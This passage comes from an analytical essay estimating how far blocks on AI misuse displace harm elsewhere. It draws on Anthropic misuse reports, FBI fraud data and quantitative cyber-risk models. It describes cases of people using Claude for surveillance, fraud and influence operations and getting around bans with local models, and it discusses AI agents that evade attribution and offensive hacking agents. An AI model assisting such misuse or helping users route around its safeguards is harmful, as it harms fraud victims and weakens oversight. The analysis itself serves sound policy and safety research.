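A block can also come too late. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering all three of the country's mobile networks. The finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant did not affect it. A weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation software that no longer needed Claude. In both cases AI had already helped with the set-up work, which a ban could not undo. The displacement share of an AI block may therefore depend on whether it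 comes before or after people have built what they need.

### Complaints about fraud

Public bodies count victims, so their figures are closer to actual harm. According to Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, the FBI included AI in its annual internet crime report for the first time in April 2026. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-assisted fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, although a few very large thefts could account for much of the average.

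One year of data cannot show a trend. The count also probably misses some frauds that used AI and includes others that did not. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Straight Arrow interviewed a woman who lost $1,200 to people posing as a celebrity's managers, and nobody knows whether they used AI. Other victims may blame AI for a convincing message that a person wrote.

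Even a perfect count would not show how much fraud AI had caused, because the FBI records whether AI was present, not what would have happened without it. The scammers might have written to the same victims by hand and deceived just as many, in which case AI added nothing to the losses. Or perhaps none of them could have managed it, in which case AI was necessary for all $893 million in the FBI's figure.

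Straight Arrow also reports that losses recorded by the Federal Trade Commission rose by 25% to about $16 billion, though it dates this to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. A former Secret Service official, who now works for a cybersecurity company, told the outlet that the rise was almost certainly due to AI. The figures make this less certain than he suggests. Even if AI had caused all of the FBI's $893 million in losses, and all of those losses were new, they would explain only a little over a quarter of the roughly $3.2 billion increase. The two agencies collect complaints differently and the FBI's count is probably too low, so AI may well have contributed more, but attributing the whole rise to AI would require assuming a very large undercount.

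A case from Anthropic gives a better idea of which costs AI has reduced in fraud. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the company paid to make video calls and do other things Claude could not.

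The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than software. The dating apps suggest that this is no longer true of at least one kind of fraud, the kind that sells conversation. They are weak evidence about fraud that persuades people to hand over their savings, which is a harder task.

Nobody had blocked the dating company's earlier methods, so this is a fall in running costs, not displacement. It does suggest how official figures could miss displacement. If police closed a scam compound and a software-run operation abroad took over its business, complaints would keep arriving, but nothing in them would link the second operation to the first.

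### Who is missing from the reports

Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. CyberScoop repeats the warning, but in its headline it generalizes about small actors from a handful of cases.

To appear in a company's misuse report, a person has to use its model, attract attention, leave enough evidence to investigate and do something interesting enough to write about. Someone who asks for help once, is refused and gives up is unlikely to appear. Suppose a company blocks 1,000 people, of whom 900 give up and 100 find another way to use its model. Investigators notice 40 of the 100 and write about the 5 most unusual. Because all five got around the block, a reader may conclude that blocks are useless, even though 900 of the 1,000 people gave up.

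There is also an opposite bias, because people who move to another company's model, or to one on their own computer, disappear from the first company's records just as people who give up do. If 600 of the 900 people in the example had moved, the company's records would look the same. Readers therefore can't tell from a collection of cases even whether it overstates or understates displacement.

Companies also see attempts more clearly than results. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, which are campaigns that use fake accounts, false news or hidden sponsorship to sway public opinion, and reports that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. AI clearly made it easier for one operation to produce articles, and it published at least 8,913 of them on about 70 invented news sites, but almost nobody read them. A similar gap between activity and harm could easily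 go unnoticed in cyberattacks and fraud, where chatbot companies have more trouble seeing whether attempts succeed.

A company reporting on its own product has reasons to exaggerate. It benefits from seeming vigilant, and it advertises its models when it says they let one person do the work of a skilled team. Anthropic does publish embarrassing details, including several cases in which its safeguards failed, which makes the individual cases more believable. But outsiders cannot examine the conversations or the cases Anthropic left out, and the comparisons with what people could have done a year earlier are the investigators' judgement.

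The companies could learn more from information they already exchange. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The companies could take every account banned in a given month, including the unremarkable ones, and record how many of the users returned, how many turned up at another company and how many neither company saw again within six months. The last number would be an upper limit on how many users stopped their misuse, since some of them would have moved to models that no company can monitor.

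## Risk models that forecast displacement under AI assistance

Misuse reports cannot show how much crime would have happened without AI, so researchers try to estimate it with risk models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each covers one kind of attacker, target and method.

### From attack steps to annual losses

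Each model multiplies four numbers: how many groups carry out this kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For one type of ransomware attack on smaller companies, the estimates without AI are 10 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

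To estimate the chance that the attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimate the chance of completing each step if the previous one has worked. They give the attackers a 60% chance of getting into the network and an 80% chance of carrying out the final encryption. Because the attackers have to complete every step, small improvements compound. If AI raised the chance of completing each of nine steps by 5%, the overall chance would rise by 55%.

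The figures without AI come mostly from government, police and security-company reports that predate criminals' widespread use of AI. For the figures with AI, nine cybersecurity experts imagined a model that could solve a particular test problem and estimated how each number would change. They then discussed and revised their answers. This took so long that the experts covered only the smaller-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the parts of five invented experts.

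The real and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. They agreed closely on the chances of success, but the real experts expected AI to increase total losses far more, in some cases over ten times as much. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The test problems were also a poor guide to some steps. For example, the experts had to judge how much a model would help with ransom negotiations from its ability to solve security puzzles. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

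### What volume uplift counts

The models measure the change in the number of attacks as volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts per actor × actors, with AI) / (attempts per actor × actors, without AI)

In the smaller-company ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely values were 12 groups making 215 attempts each with the AI of late 2025, and about 18 groups making 250 attempts each with an AI model that could solve every test problem. Compared with the original 10 groups making 200 attempts each, the volume uplift is roughly 1.3 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The risk models use averages instead of most likely values, so their ratios will differ somewhat. Newer AI models are probably closer to the second case.

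The increase in attack volume from AI was largest for phishing by amateurs and data theft by very small criminal groups. In the data-theft scenario, the AI of late 2025 did not improve the chance of success, so any extra harm had to come from more attacks or more damaging ones. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the number of attackers hardly changed and expected losses fell slightly.

Attack volume fell in only one scenario, espionage by an elite state unit. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled operators. They expected only small effects, but small reductions in several factors compound, just as improvements do.

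The other reason is statistical. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attacks is 10 and the range runs from 0 to 80, the average is 20. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges like this. The predicted fall in espionage is therefore weak evidence that AI would discourage spies, and the group that Anthropic caught using AI agents to rebuild its tools is evidence against that.

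Volume uplift can also rise without any increase in crime. Murray and colleagues arrived at their figure of 10 ransomware groups by filtering about 700 groups and individuals by size, target and method. The last step narrowed 32 suitable groups to the roughly 10 that got into networks by the method in the scenario. If AI led two of the other 22 to adopt that method, the scenario would have 12 groups and a volume uplift of 1.2, but the number of criminals would be the same. The simulated experts disagreed about whether new actors would be newcomers or existing groups changing methods.

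### Four cases instead of two

Volume uplift compares a world with AI to one without it, so even a perfect estimate of it would not give the share of harm that a block displaces. Measuring how AI changes displacement requires four cases: with and without the block, each with and without AI. The table gives an invented example.

| Case | Harm in the blocked channel | Harm in other channels | Total harm |
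|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no block | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| No AI, block | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| AI, no block | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| AI, block | 30 | 152 | 182 |

Without AI, the block removes 80 units of harm from the first channel and adds 16 to the others, a displacement share of 0.2. With AI, it removes 120 and adds 72, a share of 0.6. The block therefore prevents 48 units of harm overall with AI, compared with 64 without it.

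Total harm rises from 140 to 230 between the two unblocked cases. The rise would be the same if the final case had 92 units of harm in other channels instead of 152, but the displacement share with AI would then be only 0.1.

Real data may cover only the first and last cases if AI spreads at about the same time as the block takes effect. An observer would then see harm fall by 70 in the blocked channel and rise by 112 elsewhere, and might report a displacement share of 1.6. Half of that rise consists of growth that AI would have caused without the block (40) and displacement that would have happened without AI (16).

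Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to AI, and suggest that later versions of their risk model could multiply by the probability of getting past an AI model's safeguards. This would account for blocking, but multiplying all the harm by that probability would assume that everyone the AI model refuses gives up. Some of those people could attack without AI or use another model.

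Their method could supply the missing cases. They already model ransomware attacks on smaller and large companies, so they could ask the experts how many groups would move to smaller companies if they could no longer attack large ones, first without AI and then with it. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about displacement.

### A worked forecast

The trials can also provide a rough forecast through the earlier formula, which calculates the displacement share by multiplying the fraction of people able to switch by exp(−s/μ). Suppose some novices lose an easy channel, and the next-best one requires as much laboratory skill as the core tasks in Active Site's trial. In that trial, 6.6% of participants without AI and 5.2% of those with it completed the tasks. So few people finished that the 95% ranges are wide, at about 3% to 14% without AI and 2% to 13% with it.

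The trial did not measure the remaining cost of switching, so the range of 0.5 to 2 times the average gain is a guess. It gives values of exp(−s/μ) from 0.61 down to 0.14, which covers cases where most able people would switch and cases where few would.

For comparison, the last row of the table applies the same costs to attacks on undefended computers. Nobody has tested what share of novices could direct the agent that solved RAND's challenges, so the row uses an assumed range of 50% to 95%.

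| Next-best channel | Fraction able to use it | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, no AI | 0.03–0.14 | 0.004–0.09 |
| Laboratory work, 2025 chatbots | 0.02–0.13 | 0.003–0.08 |
| Attack on an undefended computer, 2026 agent | 0.50–0.95 (assumed) | 0.07–0.58 |

In the laboratory case, the result depends mainly on ability. Even with no switching cost, the share with AI could not exceed about 0.13. In the hacking case, the remaining switching cost matters more. Raising assumed ability from its lowest to its highest value less than doubles the share, while lowering the cost from its highest to its lowest value multiplies it by 4.5.

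These ranges understate the uncertainty. They are based on the assumptions that ability is unrelated to motive and that the remaining cost is the same with and without AI. If AI also reduced that cost from 2 to 1 times the average gain, the share would be 2.7 times as large. The laboratory figures also come from 2025 models and may be too low for current ones.

The forecast covers only novices, who may cause only a small part of the blocked harm. Suppose that skilled offenders account for 80% of that harm and have a displacement share of 0.5 whether or not they use AI. If the novices' share rises from zero to 0.58, the top of the hacking range, the overall share rises from 0.40 to only 0.52.

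### Cheaper attacks that are harder to trace

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give reasons to expect the remaining cost of cyberattacks to fall too. They focus on "trailing-edge organizations", companies with old software and few security staff. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many such companies have escaped attack because the likely profit did not justify a skilled person's time. As attacks get cheaper, attackers could turn to these companies in place of a well-defended one, as they could with the small targets in Carlini and colleagues' model.

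Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes these marginal attacks easier and less risky because it can do much of the work during an attack, lets people with less technical knowledge take part, and makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for reused software, characteristic habits and clues such as the time of day of an attack. An AI agent can write new software and work around the clock, so its attacks may reveal little about the person directing it.

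If this is right, AI lowers detection risk as well as effort, and the Texas interviews suggest that detection risk makes many repeat offenders stop. Suppose the remaining cost in the formula is twice the average gain, and the risk of punishment makes up three quarters of that cost. The proportion of able people who switch then rises from 14% to 17% if the other costs are halved, and to 29% if the risk of punishment is halved instead.

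The attribution argument is plausible, but Murphy and Stone do not measure how often investigators identify attackers with and without AI. They accept that investigators will develop new methods and expect attackers to have the advantage only in the short term. Criminals who live where the police ignore them also face little risk of arrest already, so AI can't reduce it much.

AI can also raise an attacker's yearly risk of being identified, even if it lowers the risk per attack, if the attacker makes many more attacks. If each attack has a 1% chance of leading to identification, someone who makes 20 attacks a year has an 18% chance of being identified that year. If AI halves the risk per attack but the same person makes 100 attacks, the chance is 39%. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave the danger of detection as one reason attackers might not make many more attempts.

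Murphy and Stone also consider the objection that criminals hold back to avoid provoking a government response. They reply that this restraint would be hard to maintain with many more attackers, who can't coordinate and may misjudge the damage they will cause.

*SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), likewise lists lower attack costs, a larger pool of attackers and less time for defenders to respond. But a lower barrier can still keep people out. Murray and colleagues' human experts said the hardest part of joining the ransomware business was not technical. One major supplier, LockBit, had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims are more likely to pay a group whose threats are credible. Some of the experts thought newcomers could manage without a supplier by using old, publicly available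 ransomware.

Technical barriers also vary between targets. The simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with the sophisticated parts of attacks on large power companies, but that a model able to solve all the test problems probably could. Money, contacts and reputation may therefore remain obstacles for longer than skill.

### When defenders use AI

None of these forecasts includes defenders' use of AI. Murray and colleagues left it out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster, but it could make the next-best channel harder for attackers to use. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that defenders train agents to attack the defenders' own systems and find weaknesses before attackers do. They would confine these agents to closely monitored test networks and use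 what the agents learn to train other agents that can only defend.

This would raise switching costs only if companies then fixed the weaknesses. Murphy and Stone describe how Equifax, an American credit agency, lost the records of about 148 million people in 2017 through a flaw whose fix had been available for two months. An audit years earlier had found problems with how the company handled security updates. AI could have found the forgotten, unpatched system faster, but Equifax had already failed to act on much of what it knew.

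Thapa and colleagues recommend detection at machine speed because AI leaves less time to respond. Infrastructure operators may struggle to introduce it, since they must keep old equipment running continuously and have few chances to test anything new.

Companies that already defend themselves well may benefit from AI first. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before release. Murphy and Stone also cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who found that when both sides invest more, attackers gain if investment started low and defenders gain if it started high. AI could therefore strengthen the best-defended companies while leaving the others more exposed.

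Displacement depends on which companies improve their defences. Suppose half of the attackers blocked at a large company can attack smaller ones, at a remaining cost equal to the average gain. The displacement share is then 0.18. If AI helps the smaller companies defend themselves and doubles that cost, the share falls to 0.07. If only the large company improves its defences, the share stays at 0.18, but the smaller companies face more displaced attacks because the large one blocks more attackers.
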